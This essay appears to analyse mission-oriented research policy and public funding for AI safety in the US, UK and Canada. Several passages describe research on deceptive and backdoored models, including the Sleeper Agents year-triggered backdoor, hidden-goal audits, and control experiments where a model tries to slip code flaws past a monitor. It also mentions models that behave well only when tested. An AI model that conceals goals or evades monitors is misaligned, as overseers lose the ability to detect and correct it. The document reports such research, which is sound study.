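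Other missions aim at a social problem with no agreed endpoint. In 1971 President Nixon called for an effort like the Moon program to conquer cancer. Cancer proved to be hundreds of different diseases, and more than fifty years later there is still no clear point at which the campaign would be over. Poverty and bad schools are even harder problems, because people also disagree about what has gone wrong and what a good outcome would be.

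### The case for choosing a direction

Economists usually justify public research by pointing out that companies underinvest in knowledge their rivals can copy. That is a reason to spend money, but it doesn't tell officials what to aim at. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that governments have often created markets as well as repaired them, as when US agencies paid for the early internet, and that they should do so deliberately. In *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), a report for the European Commission, she proposed that a mission should:

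1. be bold and matter to a wide public;
2. have a measurable target and a deadline;
3. be ambitious but realistic;
4. involve several disciplines, industries and kinds of organization;
5. leave room for competing solutions.

The Commission later adopted a mission to make 100 cities climate-neutral by 2030. The target sets a direction but leaves the choice of technology open, so one city might insulate its houses and another might replace its buses.

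Missions are supposed to solve a problem that Weber and Rohracher (2012) named "directionality failure" in *Legitimizing Research, Technology and Innovation Policies for Transformative Change*. An economy can produce many inventions without moving toward what people need, because nobody shares a vision of the goal, coordinates the work or funds research on the neglected parts. American AI research fits this description fairly well. Companies make AI more capable every few months, while no federal agency is responsible for the balance between capability and safety.

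Whoever sets a direction may choose a bad one, however. Andy Stirling, who also wrote about Collingridge's dilemma, wants governments to keep several directions open and to argue about them in public. In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), he proposed a way to measure how open a portfolio is. In its simplest form, diversity is

*D* = sum over every pair of options of (*d* × *p*₁ × *p*₂)

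Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two options' shares of the money, and *d* is how different they are, from 0 (the same) to 1. Suppose a funder splits its budget equally between two similar interpretability methods, with *d* = 0.2. Its diversity is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it replaces one method with research on containing untrusted models, and *d* rises to 0.8, diversity rises to 0.20. The funder still supports two projects, but a single mistaken assumption is less likely to ruin both. People will disagree about the values of *d*, and Stirling would want a funder to show how the result changes with them.

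Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, had a firm target but backed candidates based on three vaccine technologies, because officials couldn't tell which would work. Some candidates arrived late, but regulators authorized the first two vaccines within about seven months of the program's launch. The program also had a great advantage over most missions because a clinical trial could settle whether a vaccine worked.

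### The Moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix its poor city neighborhoods. Part of his answer was political, since hardly anyone stood to lose from a Moon landing, whereas a serious change to schools or housing threatens people who can block it. The other part was that engineers in 1961 understood rockets well enough to break the job into pieces and test each one, while nobody understood teaching that well. A teaching method that succeeded in one school often failed in the next for reasons researchers couldn't identify.

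In *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, Sarewitz and Nelson (2008) later turned this into a test of when research can solve a social problem. The technology should itself provide most of the causal link between problem and solution, its results should be measurable by criteria that few people dispute, and research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three conditions. A measles vaccine protects a child even in a badly run clinic, and counting cases shows whether it worked. Reading lessons do much worse because the result depends on the teacher, the child and the home.

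*Public R&D and Social Challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012) concluded that the Manhattan and Apollo projects weren't good models for research on climate change. In both projects, the government designed the program, paid for it and was the only customer, so cost mattered little. Clean energy, however, has to suit millions of buyers who spend their own money. Foray, Mowery and Nelson thought there was more to learn from American agricultural research, in which state experiment stations worked closely with local farmers.

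Alignment is closer to clean energy in this respect, because frontier companies would decide whether to use the methods a mission develops, and they would care about the cost and the effect on their products.

### A mission run by incumbents

Critics such as Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, who edited *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), argue that missions attract established companies looking for subsidies, and that officials can't easily admit failure after promising success. Another complaint is that agencies relabel existing work as missions.

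An American car program supports both points. In 1993 the Clinton administration and the three big Detroit carmakers started the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. Their goal was to build, by 2004, a production prototype of a family sedan that got about 80 miles per gallon, three times the usual figure, at no extra cost to the buyer. This was an admirable target by Mazzucato's second criterion. But the partnership had no budget of its own, and agencies supplied much of the federal share by counting existing research as part of the program.

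The National Research Council reviewed the partnership seven times, so the evidence is unusually good. In 2000 the carmakers showed concept cars that met or nearly met the mileage target. In its last review in 2001, the Council praised the engineering but found the cars far too expensive. It also recommended rethinking the goals, partly because American buyers had turned from sedans to sport utility vehicles. The Bush administration ended the program in early 2002. By then Toyota and Honda, which had not taken part in the program, were selling hybrid cars in the United States.

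The partnership produced useful work on batteries and lightweight materials, and its failure in the market doesn't show that all missions fail. But the companies that helped choose the technology already had a profitable product and little reason to replace it. Frontier AI companies would be in a similar position if they helped choose the targets of a safety mission.

Missions can also change research for a long time. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that the places and technologies that received the most American research contracts in the Second World War were still producing more patents decades later. A mission with the wrong target could therefore do more lasting harm than an ordinary grant program.

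### The Genesis Mission

The largest American mission in AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The executive order that set it up, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines federal supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, AI agents and automated laboratories. Scientists will then use the platform to work on a list of national problems. The order's aims include "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so Genesis is meant to advance AI as well as apply it.

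Genesis's headline goal, which officials added after the order, is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. The goal is bold, since Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity in the American economy had been falling by about 5 percent a year. But they measured productivity as economic growth per effective researcher, and Genesis has no official measure. If officials counted papers per dollar, an AI system that drafted papers quickly could double measured productivity without any new discoveries.

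Some of the challenges have clearer goals. The Department of Energy's full list of 33 challenges, *Genesis Mission*, includes a plan to halve drug development time within ten years. Another challenge aims to build nuclear plants in half the time and run them at less than half the cost, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. Its main criticism is that Genesis had 26 goals at the time, while the Manhattan Project had one.

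The money has arrived in stages:

| Date | Awards or commitments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Awards to develop the platform | Over $320 million |
| July 2026 | 278 projects selected under a call for proposals | $293 million offered in the call |
| July 2026 | Companies and other partners promised computing, access to models, expertise and some cash | Over $800 million |
| October 2026 | 12 larger projects, and six small ones | $159 million for the 12 |

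The first figure comes from insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and the partners' promises come from the Department of Energy (2026). Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* points out that selection only opened negotiations and that the department gave no total for the awards.

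It is hard to say how much of this research is new. IFP found that the 26 original challenges came largely from existing projects at the national laboratories and that most of the money came from the department's regular budget. This resembles the car partnership, but the open competition brought in many university teams, and some of them have probably changed their plans. The president also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum research to support Genesis. Before the July awards, the House had signaled that it wouldn't provide the money.

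The order requires yearly reports on the platform's condition, users, partnerships and results, such as publications and prototypes. The reports don't have to cover accidents, misuse or effects on the risks from AI. The order does require cybersecurity and careful vetting of users, which should make theft less likely, but a vetted scientist with an automated laboratory could still make something dangerous by mistake. LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, notes that the mission covers fields such as biotechnology, where the same results can often serve good and harmful ends, and suggests updating oversight to match.

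Some of the challenges are protective in Bostrom's sense. One is to detect biological threats early and trace their source. Another is to verify what a program will do under all conditions, because people can now write software much faster than they can understand it. This challenge is the closest to AI safety. The tools could help check code that AI agents write, but it is mainly about older and purchased software, and none of the 33 titles is about making AI systems themselves safe.

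### A memo and a new name

Each year the White House tells agencies which research to favor in their budget requests. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) emphasizes "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and robustness against attack, and lists better evaluation methods among additional priorities. The memo therefore includes nearly all of safety research, but it also includes work on more capable and efficient AI systems, and it sets no share of funding for any of these priorities.

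The memo "will not directly influence federal spending", as McKenzie put it, since Congress appropriates the money. NSF could already fund interpretability research before the memo, and it can still decline to. The memo may have a small indirect effect, because a program officer can point to this sentence when political appointees review an interpretability program.

That support may not last. In the memo for 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, Kratsios and Vought (2026) made Genesis a central priority and did not repeat the language on interpretability and controllability. They did tell agencies to favor AI work that industry is unlikely to do alone, and to keep "gap maps" that compare their grants with the unsolved problems in each field. An agency could use both instructions to justify safety research. But they also want companies or philanthropists to share the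 cost of more projects, which would hurt subjects without a sponsor, as at NSF's AI institutes.

The renaming order of September 29, 2026 has even less effect on what agencies can fund. It directs them to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same technologies, and that agencies needn't rewrite old regulations or contracts. Research topics that were eligible for funding before the order therefore remain eligible.

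In this case, the funder relabelled the research. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026), which announced the October awards, describes the research as SI. Half of the 12 larger projects still had "AI" in their names, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Safety researchers have a particular reason to dislike the change, because they already used "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. A call for proposals on the safety of super intelligence might now refer to that or to ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts mail. Anyone who repeats Bateyko and Levy's search of grant notices will also need to add the new term.

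The order could have a larger effect later, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and changes to existing laws. If Congress adopted a narrower definition and tied research funding to it, some AI techniques could lose their eligibility.

### Could alignment be a mission?

OpenAI has already tried something close to an alignment mission. In July 2023 it gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team would also have to convince other researchers, with evidence and arguments, that the problems were solved. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. A public mission would be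 harder for one company to cancel, but it would still need a better definition of success than expert agreement, which might never come.

Alignment as a whole does poorly on Sarewitz and Nelson's first two rules. No known method works in every new model the way a vaccine works in every clinic. People also dispute the criteria for success, because a developer and a user may intend different things and a model can't always satisfy both. Alignment does better on the third rule, because companies already train their models further on human or automated feedback before release, and a better technique could fit into that process.

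Even if everyone agreed on how a model should behave, testing could not show that it always would. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After passing a million tests, a model could still have a failure rate of three in a million. At that rate, a model that performs a billion tasks a day might fail 3,000 times a day.

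The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. That assumption could fail if a deceptive model behaves well only when it suspects a test. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, which shows that dangerous behavior can survive such training. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often such behavior arises by accident.

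A mission could instead pursue narrower targets that people can test.

| Partial target | Possible test | What a pass would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden goals | Auditors examine a set of models, some of which a separate team has trained to pursue a secret goal | Goals that arise by accident may be harder to find |
| Containing a model that may be hostile | Attackers direct a model to slip sabotage past its monitors | A more capable model may invent attacks that people didn't |
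| Refusing harmful requests | Paid attackers get a fixed number of hours to trick the model | Somebody may find a new trick later |
| Stopping on request | Testers interrupt AI agents when stopping means failing at their task | The model may obey only when it suspects a test |

Researchers have tried small versions of the first two. Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Greenblatt and colleagues (*AI Control*, 2023) had GPT-4 try to plant flaws in code while a weaker but trusted model, with limited human help, tried to catch them. Both experiments are closer to Apollo than to Nelson's ghetto, because a separate team knows the right answer and can check the result.

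A mission to improve audits also needs a target for false accusations, because auditors could meet a target for detection alone by flagging every model. Even a low rate of false accusations can make most accusations wrong if few models have hidden goals. Suppose ten of 1,000 models have hidden goals, and an audit catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will flag nine models with hidden goals and about 50 without, so only about 15 percent of its accusations will be right.

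DARPA's speech program showed that researchers can meet a precise target with a system few people can use, and an alignment mission could fail in the same way. Officials could reduce this risk by funding rival methods and having an independent team write new tests each year that researchers would not see in advance. Frontier companies could supply models and computing power, but they shouldn't set the passing score.

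The Genesis Mission is a practical place to start. The executive order requires the energy secretary to review and update the list of challenges every year, so the administration could add the detection of hidden goals without a new law. The department has the supercomputers for this work, and according to IFP, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the organizations that have signed agreements with the department. Congress would still have to provide the money, or the department would have to take it from other work.

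## What governments now fund on AI safety

Official tables don't list AI safety separately, so estimating how much the United States spends on it means sorting individual grants. NSF publishes a title, an amount and an abstract for each award. A researcher can search these for terms such as "machine learning", discard the false matches, and judge each remaining project's purpose from its abstract. An abstract may omit one of a project's aims or emphasize one that takes up little of the work, but the estimate depends even more on what the researcher counts as safety.

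How much of a funder's AI spending counts as safety research depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers only research on AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, while a broad one covers any research meant to make AI systems reliable, understandable, fair or protective of privacy.

| Invented grant | Amount | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect when a language model conceals its goals | $0.5 million | Yes | Yes |
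| Keep a road-sign reader accurate in snow | $1 million | No | Yes |
| Explain to doctors why software flagged an X-ray | $0.5 million | No | Yes |
| Train a model on patients' records without exposing them | $1 million | No | Yes |
| Reduce racial bias in hiring software | $0.5 million | No | Yes |
| Halve the cost of training a language model | $1.5 million | No | No |
| Beat the best score on an image-recognition test | $1 million | No | No |
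| Predict rainfall from satellite images | $1 million | No | No |
| Spot dangerous sequences in orders for synthetic DNA | $1 million | No | No |
| Build a university computing cluster | $2 million | No | No |
| Safety share of the money | | 5 percent | 35 percent |

Counting grants instead of dollars would give shares of 10 and 50 percent. A still broader definition that included using AI against other dangers would add the DNA project and raise the share of the money to 45 percent.

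### An estimate for 2018 to 2022

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* used a broad definition of "trustworthy AI" to estimate its share of AI funding from NSF's computing directorate. The researchers searched the directorate's awards for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 for AI terms and found about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 abstracts at random from each year, set aside those that weren't about AI, and sorted the rest by hand. The categories included four kinds of trustworthy AI, research that makes AI more capable, and research that applies existing AI to other subjects.

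The study estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI funding in a typical year went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6 percent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each. Privacy grew from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022, although the study's summary gives slightly lower figures for both years. Including projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the total to about 18 percent.

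Under a narrower definition, AI safety might include only robustness and interpretability, which would give about 8 percent. Alignment had no category of its own. The robustness category also included methods that help vision systems learn the right patterns from data, and companies have commercial reasons to develop these methods.

The samples were too small to show much about any single year. If 60 of a year's 100 abstracts were about AI, and 12 percent of those were about trustworthy AI, the true share could plausibly be from 4 to 20 percent. A 2 percent share would be about one grant. Pooling all five years narrows the range to roughly 8 to 16 percent, so the overall estimate is much more reliable than the finding that the share held steady. The real uncertainty is larger because grants differ in size and a single big award can dominate a year's total. The researchers asked readers to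 treat their figures with caution.

Most grants for this research evidently came through ordinary programs, so counting only programs with safety or fairness in their titles would have missed most of it. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that programs with such titles received around $20 million a year, about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million for all of NSF's AI research.

These figures are out of date, since the last grants in the sample are from September 2022, before ChatGPT and before NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. One of the study's recommendations was that NSF ask every AI applicant how their project contributes to trustworthy AI and have reviewers favor good answers. Following it would make the study harder to repeat, because applicants would have a reason to relabel their work, and that could greatly raise the measured share.

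### AI Forge

The clearest American example of current safety funding is AI Forge, a program that DARPA and NSF run with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its subjects come from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led program on understanding why AI models behave as they do, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack.

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to turn these subjects into a research agenda. DARPA's resulting guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, calls the agenda a consensus and sets out 15 research problems that, according to NSF, companies have neglected because the problems lack immediate commercial uses. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), by the program's manager at DARPA, lists companies, security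 agencies, NSF and NIST as participants in the workshop, but no universities. University researchers will do the work but seem to have had little say in choosing the problems.

DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months, much more often than most funders revise theirs. The second version added a fourth area, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system's results.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the program's website, explains how a team wins money:

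1. A university submits one five-page proposal, aimed at one of the research problems.
2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, passes the proposals to a governing council.
3. The council invites some of the teams to a "Pitch Day".
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The winners have 12 months to do the research and then demonstrate their results to the council.

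DARPA leads the program, with NSF as co-lead. The frontier companies serve as a scientific advisory board, and a second board represents national security agencies. Marge's chart of these bodies doesn't show how much the companies' advice influences the council's choice of projects.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, anticipated several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. In the first cycle, the cap was $1.5 million per award, including labor and overhead. Teams estimate their computing needs but leave the cost out of their main budget, so computing is provided on top of the cap. For many universities, it could matter more than the money. Ten awards at the cap would cost $15 million, about what NSF was to contribute to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

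Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign nationals can take part, even as technical leads, but each needs approval before the pitch. These rules make sense for an agency worried about espionage, but they also reduce the number of experts available in a small field, because many people who study AI at American universities are foreign citizens.

The program restricts which foreigners may take part in the research, but it asks teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, which lets anyone use and modify it, including in products they sell. This removes one obstacle for companies that want to adopt a university's method. It also means that the program can't keep a safety technique from a foreign government.

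In August 2026 the program's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any awards by early December, so it is too early to judge the research. The program's design can only be compared with what is known about other grants.

The 12-month limit is the most doubtful part of that design. It suits a team that already has a method and needs computing power to test it. But a year's money won't fund a doctoral student through a degree, and a professor can take on such a project briefly and then return to other work, as British researchers with targeted grants tended to do. DARPA hopes that companies will invest in lines of research that look promising after a year. That would solve the problem, but DARPA chose these subjects because companies had neglected them.

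Defense agencies are more likely to use the results because they helped choose the problems. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, supports the program, arguing that bringing government together with companies and academics will help get alignment research into government and military systems.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's Alignment Project is the largest public program found here that is specifically about alignment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

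The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round supported more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average is roughly £450,000 per project. At the launch, the coalition also offered £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Private investors offered capital for alignment methods that a company could sell.

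*The Alignment Project*, the UK government's call for proposals, mainly seeks research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they are trying to, and on how to build systems that don't try. This is close to the narrow definition. The expert advisers who guide the program include Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

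Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Those who passed had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of an assigned "research sponsor". The institute aimed to make its decisions less than four months after launch. A sponsor can help a physicist or psychologist new to alignment ask a useful question, which matters because researchers seldom apply for grants far from their own work, as Myers found. The sponsor can also push proposals toward what the institute already believes, much as DARPA's program managers can.

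The project accepted applications from universities, nonprofits and companies in any country. A foreign professor at an American university could lead the work. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the first 60 projects were spread across eight countries. Accepting applicants from any country is probably a better policy for alignment than AI Forge's, because a method that makes models safer helps people in Britain wherever its inventor lives.

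Canada funds some AI safety projects through CIFAR, a research organization that its government supports. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, for a first-year total of $660,000.

| Lead researcher | Project |
|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Use game theory to guarantee limits on misbehavior when several AI agents work together |
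| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Find out whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists correction |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Use simulated physics data, where the right answers are known, to study how models learn |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimate failure rates too small for ordinary testing to detect |

Insurers and engineers have long estimated the chance of events too rare to have happened yet, and Jiang wants to apply similar statistical methods to language models.

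Kahn's project is harder to classify because part of it concerns scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. Better formulas could help people foresee dangerous abilities, but they could also help a company train a stronger model for less money. Someone reading the abstract might reasonably classify the project as capability research, even though an alignment program funded it.

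In February 2026 Capacity expected a second round of the project's grants later in the year. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grant programs. Researchers who changed subject for this money therefore can't count on it continuing.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took a very different approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program designed by the mathematician David Dalrymple. He wanted people to be able to use a powerful model safely without trusting it, whereas most alignment researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy.

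For an AI system that helps run a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as harm, such as a blackout. The AI would then have to submit each plan with a proof that the chance of harm stays below a set limit. A separate program, small enough for people to check thoroughly, would verify the proof and block any plan that failed.

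A proof of this kind covers only what is in the mathematical model. If the engineers forgot that ice can bring down power lines, a plan could pass and still black out a city. The method suits grids and factories much better than chatbots, because nobody can write down every harmful thing one might say.

ARIA originally planned to fund three kinds of work: mathematical tools, AI that could use them, and trials in industry. In 2025 it offered £18 million to create a single new organization for the AI part. It then dropped that plan and moved the program toward the mathematical tools, as commercial models were quickly becoming good at mathematics and programming.

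This change seems sensible. The £18 million would have gone partly to capability research in an area where companies were advancing quickly anyway, so it would have added less with every month that passed. By contrast, few companies have much reason to build tools for stating exactly what an AI system must never do. The change also shows the advantage of an agency that can redirect its money mid-program, although it presumably disappointed teams that had spent months preparing bids for the new organization.

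### Britain's October 2026 package

In October 2026, the British government announced about £600 million for AI, much of it to defend against security threats. The amounts below come from Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

| Purpose | Government money |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £165 million |
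| Cyber defense | £130 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Investment in British companies using AI in robotics and manufacturing | £60 million |
| AI research and procurement contracts | £60 million |
| Local AI projects | £30 million |
| Research on AI's economic effects | £23 million |
| Chip design academy | £18 million |
| Prize for using AI on public policy problems | £15 million |
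| Total of the listed items | £621 million |

None of these budget lines is reserved for alignment. Some of the institute's £120 million will probably go to it, but the institute also tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Reuters gives no breakdown. Even if all of it went to alignment, that would be 19 percent of the package. If biosecurity and cyber defense also counted as AI safety, the share would be 67 percent. A minister could truthfully cite that higher figure even though the government hasn't promised any money to alignment researchers.

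Protecting people from AI-assisted attacks is still a good use of public money. Detecting a new virus early helps whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or someone following an AI model's instructions. Early detection is a protective technology in Bostrom's terms, and it doesn't depend on any AI company's cooperation. But it doesn't stop a model from pursuing its own goals.

OpenAI and Anthropic also promised the biosecurity work up to £200 million in model credits, which let researchers use the companies' models without paying. The credits are in addition to the £621 million. They are worth less than the same amount of cash because researchers can't spend them on anything else, such as a biologist's salary. A laboratory that had planned to buy £200 million of access would save the full amount, but one that needed only £20 million would save £20 million. If providing £1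 of access costs the companies 40 pence, for example, the full £200 million in credits would cost them £80 million.

### What each funder means by safety

In AI Forge, a safe system is one that a commander can rely on. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. DARPA takes the problem seriously, including the possibility that a model learns unintended goals. The agenda focuses much less on people other than the operator, such as a user misled by a commercial chatbot.

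The federal center that works with DARPA has a narrower brief. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, lost the word "safety" from its name in June 2025 (NIST, 2025), and has since lost "AI" as well, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A risk that no current model can demonstrate, such as losing control of a far more capable system, fits poorly in that category. The page also directs the center to look for covert malicious behavior in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but doesn't direct it to do the same for American ones. In practice, its staff take a somewhat wider view and have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

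The UK AI Security Institute justifies the Alignment Project mainly by the danger from future systems. Bias, privacy and fraud are mostly outside the project's scope. Canada's program is broader and has also funded work on synthetic evidence in court and on inequality between languages.

A psychologist studying why some chatbots encourage users' delusions could interest AI Forge only if the work helped national security. Safeguarded AI would want a mathematical definition of a delusion. The Alignment Project might accept the work as a study of unintended behavior, though its call emphasizes threats to collective security. The psychologist's best chance might be Canada or an ordinary NSF program, where the proposal would compete with every other subject in the field. This problem is already harming people, but funders can easily miss it when each defines safety by its own mission.

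### Should companies help set the agenda?

Frontier companies helped write AI Forge's agenda, and they help pay for the Alignment Project. Including them makes sense because they know how their models fail, often long before outsiders do, and because academics can't do much research on the most capable models unless the companies give them access. Companies are also more likely to adopt a university's safety method if they asked for it.

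Some of what DARPA offers companies in return is more worrying. On its program page, DARPA tells them that AI Forge will let them draw on the country's best university researchers and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Verification here means checking that a system does what its maker claims. A company that helps design those checks has an interest in making sure its own models can pass them.

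Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, raised a similar objection in *Nature* in 2019, when Amazon agreed to pay half of a $20 million NSF program on fairness in AI. NSF chose the projects, but Benkler argued that Amazon still had the means to promote research that suited its aims. A 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues supports the general concern. It covered 36 studies of corporate sponsorship, many about health, and found that companies tend to favor research on things they can sell. Those companies mostly paid for research directly, so the review is weaker evidence about programs like NSF's, where officials choose the projects.

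The way DARPA set its agenda could also let companies keep subjects off it. When participants have to reach a consensus, one of them can block a subject it dislikes, and the published list doesn't show what was dropped. Obvious candidates for removal would be a study of how much harm a product does, or a test that regulators could use to decide when to block a release. There is no evidence that this happened at the January workshop, and the agenda does include containing untrusted AI agents, a subject that could reflect badly on the companies that sell them.

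Britain's arrangement raises a different conflict of interest. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes, and OpenAI and Anthropic both support its grant program. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Zico Kolter, who advises the program, also sits on OpenAI's board. The institute still had good reason to want his advice, because he is a leading researcher on attacks against AI models.

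The government could easily replace OpenAI's £5.6 million with less than 5 percent of the institute's new £120 million, which would remove one reason to doubt the institute's independence. Access to models is much harder to replace. Without a law that compels companies to provide it, the institute and any grantee who needs their credits depend on the companies' goodwill. A researcher who hopes to expose a serious flaw in a model may hesitate if the experiment requires its maker's help, even if the maker would never have objected.

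Companies can also benefit from seeing what universities are planning. In a request for information, DARPA asked each university to name its key AI researchers and describe their expertise, and warned that representatives of frontier companies might later read the answers. Companies could use the answers to give better technical advice or to recruit the researchers.

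## How to build an alignment-aware portfolio

An alignment-aware portfolio is one in which officials allocate research funding taking into account its expected effect on AI risk. To build one, they have to decide how much to spend on safety research in total, how to divide that money among lines of research, how to fund each line (through grants or prizes, for example), and when to move the money elsewhere.

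### A third for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this share as comparable to spending on capability research, so it is more a judgment about balance than an estimate of what safety would cost. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that some safety problems would persist as AI systems became more capable, and the later finding that larger models still lie under pressure supports this.

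A third of federal spending on AI research in 2025 would be about $790 million counting only core AI, or $1.4 billion including AI research within other fields. A third of OpenAI's reported research and development spending would be over $6 billion, more than the government spends on all AI research. A quota that applied only to public funders would therefore leave most of the imbalance in place.

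A quota also gives agencies a reason to relabel grants. An agency with the ten invented grants used earlier to compare definitions could raise its safety share from 5 to 35 percent just by choosing the broad definition. An agency that spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on capability could raise its safety share to a third by cutting capability spending to $20 million, without doing any more safety research.

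A quota can expose a large shortfall. NSF's computing directorate would have missed a one-third target even under the Federation of American Scientists' generous definition. That comparison would become less reliable once grants depended on it, because applicants would learn which words make a proposal count toward the target.

An agency that went from 10 percent to a third in one year would also run short of specialists. Much of the new money would raise the salaries of existing ones or pay for relabelled projects. A dollar commitment that grows over several years would be harder to game, and universities could plan around it.

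### Which lines experts favor

Researchers have written many lists of safety priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, has sections on evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and secure testing facilities. But a funder also needs to know which subjects to pay for first.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank them. They invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in universities, and most of the rest worked in companies or nonprofits. They chose fields they knew and rated areas within them, from a list of 105. For each area, they said how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

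- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each.

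| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
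| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and planted instructions | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |
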